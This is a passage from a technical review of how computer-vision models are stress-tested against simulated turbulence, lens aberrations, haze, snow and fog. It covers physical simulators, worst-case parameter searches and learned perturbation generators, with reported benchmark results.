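The best argument for simulators is that their settings describe real imaging conditions. Zhang and colleagues control their simulator with distance, focal length, F-number, wavelength, scene size and sensor resolution. An earlier collection used D/r0 together with a blur size that its makers chose by eye. Zeng and colleagues define twelve sets of conditions by distance, focal length, F-number, Cn², height, wind speed and exposure time. A security firm can look up most of these settings for its own camera and measure the rest.

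The car on the desert road was filmed with a 400 mm lens from about 500 metres away. If Cn² was 10⁻¹³, the top of its usual range, r0 was about 1.4 cm. At f/5.6, a common setting, the lens has an aperture of 7.1 cm, so D/r0 would be about 5. A tester can run the detector at that value and then at the value for a cooler morning. Unlike an l∞ radius of 8/255, these values correspond to times of day, so the tester can report both results in terms the firm understands.

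Test results also carry over to conditions that nobody simulated. Suppose a detector behind a 20 cm lens begins to miss cars when D/r0 reaches 4. Since r0 shrinks as the distance to the power 3/5, the detector should work out to about 5.9 km at Cn² = 10⁻¹⁵ but only to about 590 metres at 10⁻¹⁴. These distances are rough, because a distant car also covers fewer pixels and the detector may miss it for that reason alone. A shared scale would also help readers compare studies, such as the two simulated YOLO11 tests by Hill and colleagues.

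Simulated turbulence can be checked in a way that most image effects cannot. A tester can generate thousands of phase patterns and plot the average squared phase difference between two points against their separation r. On logarithmic axes, the results should lie on a line with a slope of 5/3 and a height set by r0, except at the smallest separations, which 36 Zernike shapes cannot reproduce. Critics of GAN-generated turbulence object that nobody can verify it this way. Testers can also compare simulated turbulence directly with the real thing. Chan and Chimitt describe a set-up in which a camera films a grid of bright points on a monitor through a row of heat chambers. Each recorded spot is a real point spread function that testers can compare with simulated ones.

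For average-case testing, the theory provides probabilities, which a list of allowed images does not. D/r0 determines the distribution of the Zernike coefficients, so a thousand random draws from that distribution are a fair sample of what the camera would record under those conditions. The tester still needs to know how often each level of turbulence occurs at the site. That depends on the local weather, and instruments can measure it.

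Finally, a simulator provides the clean originals that real footage lacks, and it can separate the shifts from the blur. Zhang and colleagues supply versions of their videos with only the shifts. By running a detector on these and the full versions, a tester could find out whether the detector misses a car because its outline wobbles or because the blur has removed detail.

### Known errors

These advantages depend on the simulator being accurate, and every fast simulator simplifies. Chan and Chimitt assume that turbulence only delays light and ignore changes in its brightness, which limits their model to weak and moderate turbulence. They justify this partly by arguing that restoring a wide view through strong turbulence is hopeless. That argument is reasonable for image restoration but less convincing for stress-testing, where severe conditions are of most interest.

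Three papers from 2026 identify further weaknesses. All three are about image restoration, in this case removing turbulence from images, and they judge simulated data by how well a restoration network trained on it cleans up real footage. None tests a classifier or detector on the distorted images themselves, though other researchers have trained thermal-camera detectors on simulated turbulence. An error that matters for restoration may make little difference to whether a detector misses a car, and the reverse is also possible.

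Turbulence distorts a nearby object less than a distant one because the camera sees it through less air. With constant Cn², D/r0 for a car at 100 metres is a quarter of its value for a lorry at 1 km. Hu and colleagues point out that standard phase-to-space data have the same turbulence strength at every distance, so either the car is distorted too much or the lorry too little. They therefore estimate the depth of each pixel with a neural network and weaken the distortion for nearer objects.

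The same restoration network, TurbNet, was trained separately on each kind of data and applied to real long-range footage. Training on the depth-aware data improved its NIQE score, where lower is better, from 7.397 to 6.980, and its MUSIQ score, where higher is better, from 46.554 to 51.996. Both measures estimate image quality without a clean original for comparison, so a result can score well by looking natural even if it is incorrect.

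The new simulator has faults of its own. For nearer objects, it mixes the blurred image with the sharp one, which leaves a faint sharp copy under the blur, whereas real air would produce a narrower blur. It also applies the shifts after the blur, while ATSyn applies them before. Its shifts grow with distance to the power 3/5, but Chan and Chimitt's formula implies a square root. At a tenth of the full distance, the simulator's shifts are therefore 25% of their full size when they should be 32%.

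In a 1-millisecond exposure, the air is practically frozen and the picture is mainly warped. In a 40-millisecond exposure, the camera averages over many states of the air and the picture is mainly blurred. Zeng and colleagues criticise earlier simulators for using a single fixed exposure, or for offering only "short" and "long". Their simulator allows any exposure time τ by treating a lens of diameter D as if its diameter were D + vτ, where v is the wind speed. In a 5 m/s wind, air moves 10 cm during a 20-millisecond exposure, so a 20 cm lens behaves like a 30 cm one. Modelling exposure time this way could matter a good deal for security cameras, which need longer exposures at dusk.

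The measured benefit is small. Zeng and colleagues trained one restoration network on three versions of their data and tested it on real footage. Its score on NIQE, an image-quality measure where lower is better, was 4.355 with a fixed exposure of 1 millisecond, 4.297 with short and long exposures, and 4.212 with continuous ones. Moving from short and long exposures to continuous ones improved the score on BRISQUE, a similar measure, only from 55.123 to 55.050.

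Such scores may be unreliable. Zeng and colleagues also compared their data with ATSyn and with an older simulated collection. All four restoration networks scored worse on BRISQUE when trained on ATSyn than when trained on the older collection. But a text reader run on restored frames of real signs did clearly better when the networks were trained on ATSyn than when they were trained on the older data, and came within 1.15% of the result with Zeng and colleagues' own data. The reading test seems more relevant than BRISQUE to what a vision system can recognise.

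The paper also shows how units help catch mistakes. Its blur formula divides a length by a "coherence length", but the printed expression for the coherence length has no units. The printed version is probably missing a factor, and a reader can see this without running any code.

**Differences from real turbulence.** If two simulators both reproduced real turbulence, a network should perform equally well whichever one it trained on. Liu, Zou and Anantrasirichai (2026), in *ReMATF*, tested this on ATSyn and a second simulated collection, DeTurb. They scored restored images by PSNR, which measures closeness to the clean original in decibels; a gain of 3 dB halves the mean squared error. On ATSyn, a network called MAMAT scored 24.84 dB when trained on ATSyn and 24.36 dB when trained on DeTurb. On DeTurb, another network scored 0.41 dB lower when trained on ATSyn than when trained on DeTurb. Liu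 and colleagues attribute the losses to biases specific to each simulator. The losses are modest, but they imply that at least one of the simulators differs from real turbulence.

Adding real footage made a much larger difference. Liu and colleagues added 390 clips from 28 real turbulent scenes to 878 simulated sequences. Their restoration network's PSNR on their benchmark of real moving scenes rose from 25.13 to 27.84 dB, which cuts the mean squared error by almost half. This suggests that the simulated data lacked an important feature of real turbulence.

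It is harder to say how much the simulated clips lacked, because the real footage has no clean originals. Liu and colleagues used an older restoration method to produce the clean targets for the training clips, and methods from the same family to produce the reference images for the benchmark. The network may therefore have improved partly by learning to imitate the older method's output. On simulated test videos, which have true clean originals, adding the real clips to the training data raised PSNR by only 0.28 dB, from 30.41 to 30.69.

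## Searching physical parameters for the worst distortion

Most tests with physical simulators use settings that the tester chose or drew at random. But a tester can instead search for settings that make a vision system fail, much as PGD searches a norm ball. This search requires no photographs of bad weather and no learned generator, and each failure comes with the physical values that produced it. Random settings can overstate a system's robustness, and *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* (2022) argues that tests on random weather reveal little about the worst case.

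### Gradients through a simulator

Let ψ be a list of physical settings and s(ψ, x) the image that the simulator makes from a clean image x. The search is

maximise ℓ(f(s(ψ, x)), y) over all ψ within fixed bounds.

For weather, the tester can look for a different ψ for each image. A lens stays the same from one photograph to the next, so it makes more sense to look for a single ψ that gives the highest average loss over many images.

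A pixel search on a typical ImageNet photograph adjusts 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, while a search for uniform haze adjusts only the airlight A and the scattering coefficient β. With two settings, the tester can try every combination of 20 values of each, which takes 400 runs. Searches over more settings need a gradient, so every step of the simulator has to be differentiable.

The haze formula shows why a physical search is so much more restricted than a pixel search. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for pixel value i, thickening the haze changes the loss at the rate

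∂ℓ/∂β = Σ gᵢ · dᵢ tᵢ (A − Jᵢ).

Some of these terms are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, whereas a pixel search prevents any cancellation by setting the direction of each change separately.

Many simulators contain yes-or-no steps, which have no useful gradient. A snowflake is either in front of a wall or behind it, and moving it slightly makes no difference until it suddenly disappears. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, replace this step with a gradual one. The visibility of a flake at depth d, where the scene behind it has depth D, is

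V = 1 / (1 + exp(κ(d − D))).

V is close to 1 in front of the wall and close to 0 behind it. The steepness κ is 250 for drawing the image and 30 for computing gradients, because a gentler slope gives the search a usable gradient over a wider range.

Photorealistic driving simulators are generally not differentiable. *UnDREAM* (2026) connects such simulators to a differentiable renderer, but its search alters the surfaces of objects, and the user sets the weather by hand.

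### From single aberrations to the worst lens

Researchers have taken the method furthest for lens blur. A real lens delays light by slightly wrong amounts across its opening, and the Zernike polynomials from the turbulence simulators can describe this error too:

W = λ Σ Aᵢ Zᵢ.

Each coefficient Aᵢ is the amount of one aberration, measured in wavelengths. Coma, for example, gives a point of light a comet-like tail, and astigmatism stretches the point in one direction. W determines the blur kernel as it does in the turbulence simulators.

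*Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) introduced OpticsBench, a benchmark that applies one aberration type at a time, and *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) extended it. OpticsBench has four aberration types, each at five severities, and matches the size of its kernels to the disc-shaped defocus blur in ImageNet-C. Its kernels differ for red, green and blue, so edges gain coloured fringes. Applying every type and severity to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs produces a million test images.

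Average accuracy across 13 representative classifiers fell from 76.6% to 42.7%. It fell further, from 88.0% to 35.2%, when five classifiers had to tell car models apart, a task that depends on small details. The mean average precision of eight object detectors dropped from 0.468 to 0.257. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was among the weaker classifiers, which is further evidence that robustness within a norm ball doesn't carry over to blur.

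Simple disc blur is a weak guide to choosing a classifier that must handle optical aberrations. Müller and colleagues ranked the 50 best classifiers under disc blur and under each aberration, all at the second-highest severity, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. Without the models trained specifically for robustness, τ was 0.36 for defocus with spherical aberration, 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.29 for trefoil (a three-pointed blur) and 0.06 for coma. A τ of 0.34 means that about 67% of pairs keep their order. For coma the figure is 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

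These low values are probably due in part to the choice of models, because many of the 50 best have nearly equal scores, so small differences can reorder them.

The next benchmark, LensCorruptions, uses combinations of aberrations found in real lens designs. Müller and colleagues traced light through 718 published designs and selected 100 that cover the range from sharp to soft. They computed the blur at five distances from the centre of the picture. On 5,000 photographs from a hundred ImageNet classes, the average accuracy of twelve classifiers fell from 81.0% to 67.8%. The same classifiers averaged 48.3% on OpticsBench, so the aberrations in OpticsBench are much harsher than those of typical photographic lenses. Accuracy on LensCorruptions fell by 10.2 percentage points at the centre of the picture and by a further 7.4 towards the edge. On 1,000 COCO photographs, the score for eight detectors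 fell from 0.470 to 0.386.

Model rankings on the two benchmarks agree fairly well. Both benchmarks put 53 of the 66 pairs among the twelve classifiers in the same order, although the largest vision transformer drops from first place on OpticsBench to sixth on LensCorruptions. Only one pair of detectors changes order. A single blur type therefore seems enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between models of similar quality.

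LensCorruptions also makes simplifications. It applies one kernel across each small photograph, as if the photograph were a crop from a much larger sensor, and leaves out sensor noise and lens flare. It also assumes that lenses are manufactured exactly as designed.

Adverse Lens Corruption searches for failures, which neither benchmark does. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions*, a 2025 workshop paper, presents it as an optical attack that finds worst-case lens blur by adjusting the Zernike coefficients with gradient descent. An optical engineer can read the resulting short list of aberrations and compare it with a lens design, which is impossible with a pattern of pixel changes. The journal version, *Parameterized Adverse Lens Corruptions to Probe Model Robustness to Optical Tolerances* (Bäuerle, Müller and colleagues, 2026), ties the search to tolerances, the deviations from a design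 that a manufacturer accepts.

Manufacturing tolerances are sensible bounds for the search. Müller and colleagues note that manufacturers test finished cameras and scrap those outside the limits. A search within those limits would look for the camera that passes inspection but serves the vision system worst. Random sampling is unlikely to find it. *Task-Driven Lens Design* (2023) simulated three copies of each of its lenses with random manufacturing errors, and the classification accuracy of the copies never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that the typical camera will perform well, but it is little evidence of how the worst one in a production run of a million would perform.

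If the parameter bounds are loose, the search may only find that more blur is worse. In LensCorruptions, sharpness and average classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, so the most harmful lens is usually a very blurry one. To learn which aberrations a model handles badly, the tester should hold the total blur fixed and vary only its shape.

### Haze, snow and fog from above

Weather searches have more freedom because weather can vary across the picture. In AdvHaze, Gao and colleagues start from A = 0.9 and β = 0.1 and take ten steps of 0.01, so neither value can move by more than 0.1. A neural network estimates the depth of each pixel. When A and β are allowed to vary across the image, a blur filter smooths both maps because the images looked noisy without it. All three colour channels share the same A at each location to avoid coloured haze.

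The scattering law determines how much contrast a pixel loses for a given β and depth, but no law determines how A and β vary across the image, and the filter only makes that variation look natural. Yet the variation accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, since uniform haze rarely misled the classifiers. Judging by the formula for ∂ℓ/∂β, this is probably because a single β for the whole image makes changes that raise the loss cancel with changes that lower it, while a map lets the search thicken the haze only where that raises the loss.

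Some of these failures transfer between networks. Varying haze designed to mislead one classifier also misled the others in about 20% to 46% of ImageNet cases.

*Distracting Downpour* tests optical flow, the task of estimating how far each point in a scene moves between two video frames. Schmalfuss and colleagues add 3,000 snowflakes to scenes from *Sintel*, an animated film with known depths and camera positions. The search then adjusts each flake's position, movement, colour and transparency to make the network predict no motion. A penalty discourages large shifts in position, but there is no hard limit.

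The physical constraint here is geometry. Flakes look smaller when far away, disappear behind objects and shift correctly as the camera moves. The appearance of the flakes and fog is only an imitation. The flakes are flat grey pictures from a small library, and the fog is made of large soft particles and doesn't follow the scattering law.

The table shows how far each network's output moved, in pixels, from its output on the clean frames. The last column is for PCFA, an attack that changes pixels within an l2 limit.

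| Network | Random snow | Searched snow | Pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

Searching for the worst snow parameters roughly doubled the effect of snow on the three most accurate networks (RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer). A buyer who relied on the pixel attack would have rejected FlowFormer, which did worst under that attack but best in snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues think that accurate networks confine a flake's motion to the flake itself, while less accurate ones spread it over a wide area.

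A changed output can be correct. Snow moves, so a network that correctly tracks a flake scores worse than one that ignores it. Schmalfuss and colleagues accept this because the correct motion is ambiguous where a flake is half transparent. The measure is more convincing when the snow found by the search makes a network predict no motion while both the camera and the flakes are moving.

Adding random snow to half of the frames in RAFT's last training phase reduced the effect of searched snow from 9.93 to 3.76 pixels. It reduced the effect of searched sparks less, from 8.47 to 5.68 pixels, and did not reduce the effect of searched fog.

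FogFool is a more recent attack on classifiers of satellite and aerial images. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, start from Perlin noise, a computer-graphics recipe for cloud-like textures. They lighten this mask C to F = 0.8C + 0.2 and blend it with the photograph x:

x′ = 0.6F + 0.4x.

The search then changes C in 20 steps of 1/255, smoothing it slightly after each step. It misled eight classifiers in an average of 96.79% of cases on a collection of 21 land-use types and 99.96% on a larger collection of 44 scene types. Without the search, fog of the same density left most of the classifiers with over 90% of their clean accuracy. Images built to mislead three of the classifiers also misled others in 51.58% of cases on the first collection and 83.74% on the second.

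FogFool uses very little physics. Its blending formula matches the haze formula with t = 0.4 everywhere and an atmospheric light F that varies by pixel. Omitting the depth map matters little, since the ground is at nearly the same distance everywhere in a view from above. But because t is constant, FogFool's white patches hide no more of the ground than its dark ones, unlike real fog, which hides more where it is thicker.

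Zhuang and colleagues' settings imply a norm bound, though they don't set one explicitly. Twenty steps can change the mask by at most 20/255, and the two blends multiply this by 0.8 × 0.6. The search can therefore change each pixel by at most about 9.6/255, compared with the same picture under smoothed but unsearched fog. This is only slightly above the usual pixel limit of 8/255. The smoothing is also very narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels per step. Much of FogFool's success may therefore come from something close to an ordinary pixel attack on a foggy picture.

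### Possible values in impossible combinations

Keeping every setting within a realistic range is a good way to keep images plausible for uniform haze, where almost any allowed pair of A and β could occur in real weather. It becomes less reliable as the number of settings grows.

The car at 50 metres keeps 37% of its contrast when β = 0.02 and 78% when β = 0.005, both realistic values of β. A search over a map of β could assign one value to the left half of the car and the other to the right half. This could happen in real air only if the edge of a fog bank happened to run along the camera's line of sight to the middle of the car. Smoothing the map would soften the edge but would not make that coincidence more likely.

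Limiting each lens aberration separately has a similar weakness. If ten equally scaled aberrations are all at their limits, the total wavefront error is √10 ≈ 3.2 times that of a lens with only one at its limit. Such a lens would probably fail a factory test of overall sharpness. The aberrations also depend on one another. A perfectly centred lens is symmetric, so it has no coma in the middle of the picture, and the same glass determines the blur at the centre and at the edge. A search that chooses coefficients freely can violate these constraints.

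Smaller limits do not solve this problem. In *Light Lies* (2021), optimised wavefront patterns with a smaller range than ordinary aberrations misled the classifiers on every object, while the ordinary aberrations hardly affected them.

A better solution is to search quantities that someone could build or measure. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) argues that blur from manufacturable lenses reflects real performance better than blur from random Zernike coefficients, and generates its test lenses with an automatic design program. A worst-case search could likewise adjust the curvature and spacing of the glass, so every result would be a lens that could exist.

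The physical plausibility of snow is harder to judge. If flakes fall independently and uniformly, every exact arrangement is equally likely, so no single arrangement the search finds is impossible. But arrangements that mislead a network may be extremely rare as a group. The search can also give two flakes at the same distance different colours, which would not happen in real snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues present the search as a test of worst-case weather and do not claim that anyone could arrange snow like this.

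### The missing turbulence search

No published study appears to have searched a turbulence simulator for images that make a classifier or detector fail, although the tools to do so exist. *TurPy* (2026) is a differentiable simulator that models a light wave travelling through the air. In both weak and strong turbulence, it agrees with theory to within about 2% on how much a laser beam widens and how much the light's brightness fluctuates. *TurPy* uses its gradients to design an optical element that compensates for turbulence. The phase-to-space transform is also differentiable.

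Existing tests use hand-picked settings. *How to Augment for Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection* (2024) used a Zernike simulator at one setting, with Cn² = 10⁻¹⁵ and a distance of 2 km. NRTK, a toolkit for testing vision systems, has an *Atmospheric Turbulence Simulation Module* that applies turbulence for conditions the tester specifies. Zeng and colleagues checked how sensitive their restoration networks were to changes around a few settings. They varied r0 by 10% either way and raised the wind speed to between 10 and 20 m/s, and the networks performed only marginally worse.

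It would be more informative to fix D/r0 and search the random patterns of shifts and blurs for one that hides the car than to search over Cn² alone. A search over Cn² would nearly always end at the strongest turbulence allowed. Limiting each Zernike coefficient separately would not work, because it would ignore the correlations between neighbouring points that Zhang and colleagues build into their simulator.

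Suppose the same coefficient at two neighbouring points has a correlation of ρ = 0.99. Let a and b be its values there, in standard deviations. The right measure of how unusual the pair is, squared, is

(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²).

For a = b = 2, this is about 4, so the pair is about 2 standard deviations from the average, which is fairly ordinary. For a = 2 and b = −2, it is 800, or about 28 standard deviations. Real air will never produce the second pair, but separate limits of ±2 on a and b would allow both.

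The tester can avoid this by searching the independent random numbers from which the simulator builds the correlated fields. However, limiting the sum of their squares is not enough. A 256 × 256 image with 36 coefficients per pixel needs about 2.4 million such numbers, and the sum normally varies by a couple of thousand between draws. Pushing the numbers 5 standard deviations in a single harmful direction adds only about 25, which is too small a change for the limit to prevent.

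A better measure would be how far the search has to go from the average pattern before the detector misses the car. If the failures lie beyond a roughly flat boundary in the space of these numbers, the distance to the boundary gives their frequency. At 2 standard deviations, about 2.3% of random frames would fail, and at 5 standard deviations, about one in 3.5 million. The worst-case search would then also estimate the failure rate on random frames, which the tester could check against random draws when failures are common enough to observe.

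## The case for learning distortions from data

Every search described so far needed a hand-written program for the distortion. Haze has a short formula and turbulence has a detailed theory that programmers can use, but wet snow on a traffic sign and changing light in a living room are much harder to program. Physicists know how light reflects from a sofa, but to simulate a new lamp position in an existing photograph, a tester would need to know the shape and material of everything in the room. The tester could instead move the lamp and take another photograph in about a minute.

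The main argument for learned generators is that some distortions are easy to record but very hard to write as equations. Wong and Kolter's method requires only pairs of images, one a distorted version of the other, and assumes nothing about the kind of distortion. Learning may also help with a weakness of physical searches, which can combine settings that are possible individually but not together. Photographs contain only combinations that occurred, so a generator trained on them may learn which settings go together, though its training doesn't guarantee this.

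### A norm ball of latent codes

Wong and Kolter define the learned perturbation set as

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

where g is the generator and z the latent code. The norm limits the code instead of the pixels, so a small change to z can cover the whole picture in fog. To search the set, a tester can run projected gradient descent on z, which means adjusting a few hundred numbers instead of thousands of pixel values.

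The generator is the decoder of a CVAE. For each training pair of a clean image x and a distorted image x̃, the encoder proposes a normal distribution of codes instead of a single code. Another network, the prior, sees only x and proposes its own distribution. Up to a constant, training minimises

½ · E‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² + KL(encoder ‖ prior),

where E averages over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution and the KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. The KL term matters because a tester with a new clean image has only the prior to show where useful codes lie. The ball in S(x) is centred on the prior's mean, and its radius is measured in the prior's standard deviations.

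To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs and take the largest distance from the prior's centre. For attacks, they consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small. A larger set misses fewer real distortions but also contains more images unlike anything anyone recorded.

The method doesn't always need many examples of each scene. In a trial on MNIST digits that a program had rotated, resized and moved, one distorted version per digit gave about the same approximation error (0.10) as an unlimited supply of new versions (0.11).

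### Two theorems about the learned set

Wong and Kolter propose two properties for a learned set. The "necessary subset" property requires S(x) to contain an image close to each recorded distortion x̃, so that a worst-case search doesn't miss it. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires random codes to have a good chance of producing an image like x̃, which matters for average-case testing and for generating training images.

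Their theorems derive both properties from the quality of the training. Both assume that the encoder, prior and decoder use normal distributions, and that training has brought the two terms of the loss below known limits. Let M be the limit on the average squared error when the codes come from the encoder. Let r be the radius that contains a share s of a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the latent code. The theorem on necessary subsets then guarantees a code within the radius

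ε = B·r + √(ΣKᵢ)

whose image differs from x̃ by a squared error of at most M/s. Here Kᵢ limits twice the KL divergence for the i-th latent number, and B is a factor that approaches 1 as the Kᵢ approach 0.

The main step of the proof is by contradiction. If every code in the central region with probability s had an error above M/s, that region alone would raise the average above M, which contradicts the assumption. So at least one code there has an error of M/s or less. With s = ½, its error is at most twice the average. The terms with B and Kᵢ convert a distance from the encoder's centre into a distance from the prior's centre.

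The sufficient likelihood theorem bounds the average error by H·M/s for codes drawn at random from the prior truncated at radius r. The factor H grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ.

These guarantees are loose. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average KL divergence was 69.3 and the code had about 500 numbers. Half of a 500-dimensional normal distribution lies within a radius of about 22. Even if the divergence is spread evenly over all the numbers, the formula gives a guaranteed radius of about 43, while Wong and Kolter used 28. With so many dimensions, H is too large for the limit on the average error to be numerically useful. The theorems are more useful as reasons to expect the method to work if training goes well.

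Direct measurements are more convincing. On test images, the closest image in the learned CIFAR-10 set had a mean squared error of about 0.005 per pixel value, compared with an average of 0.029 for random codes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 is a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range.

Neither theorem shows that everything in the set is a real distortion. Wong and Kolter explain why with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². When a is 100, the function's peak is 100 but its average over a normal distribution is below 0.01. A decoder could likewise produce good images for nearly all codes and nonsense for a few. Random sampling would almost never find those few codes, but a worst-case search looks for the kind of unusual image on which a classifier fails.

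### Corruptions on CIFAR-10

Wong and Kolter trained a generator on twelve of the common corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, leaving out the three kinds of noise. Applying each corruption to 50,000 photographs gave 600,000 pairs of original and corrupted images. Training the generator took 22 hours on one graphics card, and using it to adversarially train a classifier took another 28 hours.

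The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Known" corruptions are the twelve used in training, and "new" ones are Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. The last three columns give accuracy under a search of the learned set, with limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded corruptions.

| Training | Clean | Known | New | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
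| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| l∞ adversarial | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Programmed corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random CVAE images | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| CVAE adversarial | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

At ε = 3.9, the classifier with CVAE adversarial training scored 66.1%, against 37.2% for the one trained directly on the corruptions. Training on random CVAE images already gave 63.3%, so most of the gain came from using the generator. Searching for harmful codes during training helped more at ε = 10.2, where it raised accuracy from 43.4% to 55.6%.

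The generator's imitations made better training material than the programmed corruptions, probably because they were more varied. The generator can blend fog into blur and produce versions between the fixed corruptions, whereas the programmed training set has exactly twelve altered versions of each photograph. The classifier given ordinary l∞ training also did better than the one trained on programmed corruptions in all three searches, although it did much worse on the known corruptions.

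The radius also determines which corruptions a search can use, because each type lies at its own range of distances from the centre of the latent space. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost, snow, elastic warping and glass blur. The 66.1% at ε = 3.9 is therefore mainly a score for blur and compression. The last column is the relevant one for fog.

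Randomized smoothing also works in the latent space, with noise added to z instead of the pixels. With the largest noise level, Wong and Kolter certified 39.4% of test images at ε = 3.9 and none at ε = 10.2. These certificates are hard to use on a real camera because computing the smoothed prediction for a distorted image requires the clean original and the z that produced the distortion, and a camera in fog records neither.

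### Real changes of lighting

The lighting experiment is closer to the original argument, because nobody had a program to produce the distortion. It uses about a thousand real indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. A segmentation network labels every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper. None of the lightings counts as undistorted, so Wong and Kolter trained the generator on random pairs of photographs of the same scene.

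They then compared four ways of training the segmentation network. The table gives the percentage accuracy on recorded lightings of new scenes and under searches of the learned set. A radius of 7.35 covers half of the encoded lightings, and a radius of 17 covers all.

| Training | Recorded lightings | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
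| All recorded lightings | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random CVAE images | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| CVAE adversarial | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Adversarial training gave higher worst-case accuracy at the full radius, 35.4% against 27.1%, but on recorded lightings it was less accurate than ordinary training on the photographs, 41.7% against 45.2%. Unlike on CIFAR-10, training on random generated images gave lower accuracy than training on the photographs on every measure. At least in this experiment, generated imitations don't improve average accuracy for a firm that already has photographs under 25 lightings.

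At the full radius, some of the generated lightings cast dark shadows that began to hide the objects. Part of the drop in accuracy at ε = 17 may therefore come from images in which the material is no longer visible.

### Scoring a model with its own training generator

The CIFAR-10 results are a weak test of the argument for learning distortions, because all twelve corruptions already exist as programs whose settings a tester could search directly. Wong and Kolter acknowledge, for their MNIST trials, that an exact set of distortions is always better than a learned copy. The CIFAR-10 results show that a generator can imitate distortions whose correct form is known, but only the lighting experiment shows a generator learning something that nobody had programmed.

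A more serious problem with both experiments is that the same generator produced the harmful images for adversarial training and the images for the worst-case test. The test therefore doesn't show whether the classifier learned to resist fog or just learned the quirks of this generator, such as a slight softness in its textures. Wong and Kolter themselves say that we should expect training against a given set to give the best results on that set.

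The columns that don't use the generator are more informative, because only they provide independent evidence. On the known corruptions, as produced by the original programs, CVAE adversarial training beat training on those corruptions by 2.6 percentage points. On the new corruptions, it led by 4.9 points. At ε = 3.9, where the test used the generator, the lead was 28.9 points. Some of the difference is expected, because a worst-case search is harder than a fixed list and leaves more room for improvement.

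For lighting, adversarial training was 8.3 points ahead when the test images came from the generator but 3.5 points behind when they came from a camera. It may prepare the network for rare lightings missing from the 25 recorded ones, or only for this generator. One way to check is to run the worst-case test with another generator that has a different architecture and was trained on different scenes. If the lead disappears, the improvement was probably specific to the generator used in training.

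### Learning from unpaired photographs

Image pairs that differ only in the distortion are often impossible to collect. A road in a snowstorm has different traffic and light from the same road in July. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, therefore train generators on two unpaired collections of images, such as traffic signs in clear weather and traffic signs in snow, without needing labels. They call such a generator a model of natural variation.

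Training aims to match whole collections of images instead of single images. If x is a random image from A and z a random code, the images g(z, x) should have the same distribution as the images in B. Different codes should give different amounts of snow, from a light dusting to a blizzard. Robey and colleagues mostly use MUNIT, an image-translation network that combines two autoencoders with two GANs. It separates each image into its content, such as the sign, and everything else, such as the weather. To make a snowy version, it keeps the content and decodes it with a new weather code of only eight numbers between 0 and 1.

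Matching distributions is a much weaker requirement than reproducing the target image in a pair. A generator that ignored x and produced random pictures of snowy signs could match B perfectly, but a stop sign might come out as a speed limit sign. MUNIT's separate content code is meant to prevent this. A subtler error could still occur if the two collections differ in more than weather. For example, if people drive less in snow, the snowy photographs will contain fewer cars, and a generator can match them better by removing some cars, which would make the original label wrong.

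Robey and colleagues use the generator in three training methods. Each trains a classifier on both clean and generated images, but they choose the codes differently:

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws random codes.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws codes k times and keeps the draw with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) improves the codes with several steps of gradient ascent.

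MRT may be less severe than it sounds, because the published pseudocode compares total losses over a whole batch of images, so the losses of easy and hard codes largely average out. If the losses are independent and roughly normal, choosing the highest-loss draw out of ten for a batch of 64 raises the loss per image by about 0.19 standard deviations, compared with about 1.54 if the highest-loss code out of ten were chosen separately for each image.

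The approach also covers known distortions. If g(z, x) is x + z with a limit on the size of z, the approach becomes ordinary adversarial training, and if g rotates the image by an angle z, the search is over angles. Robey and colleagues also combined generators to prepare classifiers for two distortions at once, and applied generators trained on one dataset to others. On parts of ImageNet-C, they report gains of up to 30 percentage points over the methods they compared against. They justify learning distortions by claiming that no analytic models describe how to change the weather in an image. That claim is too strong for haze, which the scattering formula describes, but reasonable for snow on a sign.

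### Traffic signs in snow and rain

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared the three methods on CURE-TSR, a collection of small traffic-sign images in 14 classes. They trained classifiers on 19,610 images without added distortion and tested them on the dataset's own snow and rain images, with 3,334 images at each of five severities. This experiment avoids the main weakness of the worst-case scores on CIFAR-10 because the test images don't come from the training generator. Each result averages five training runs.

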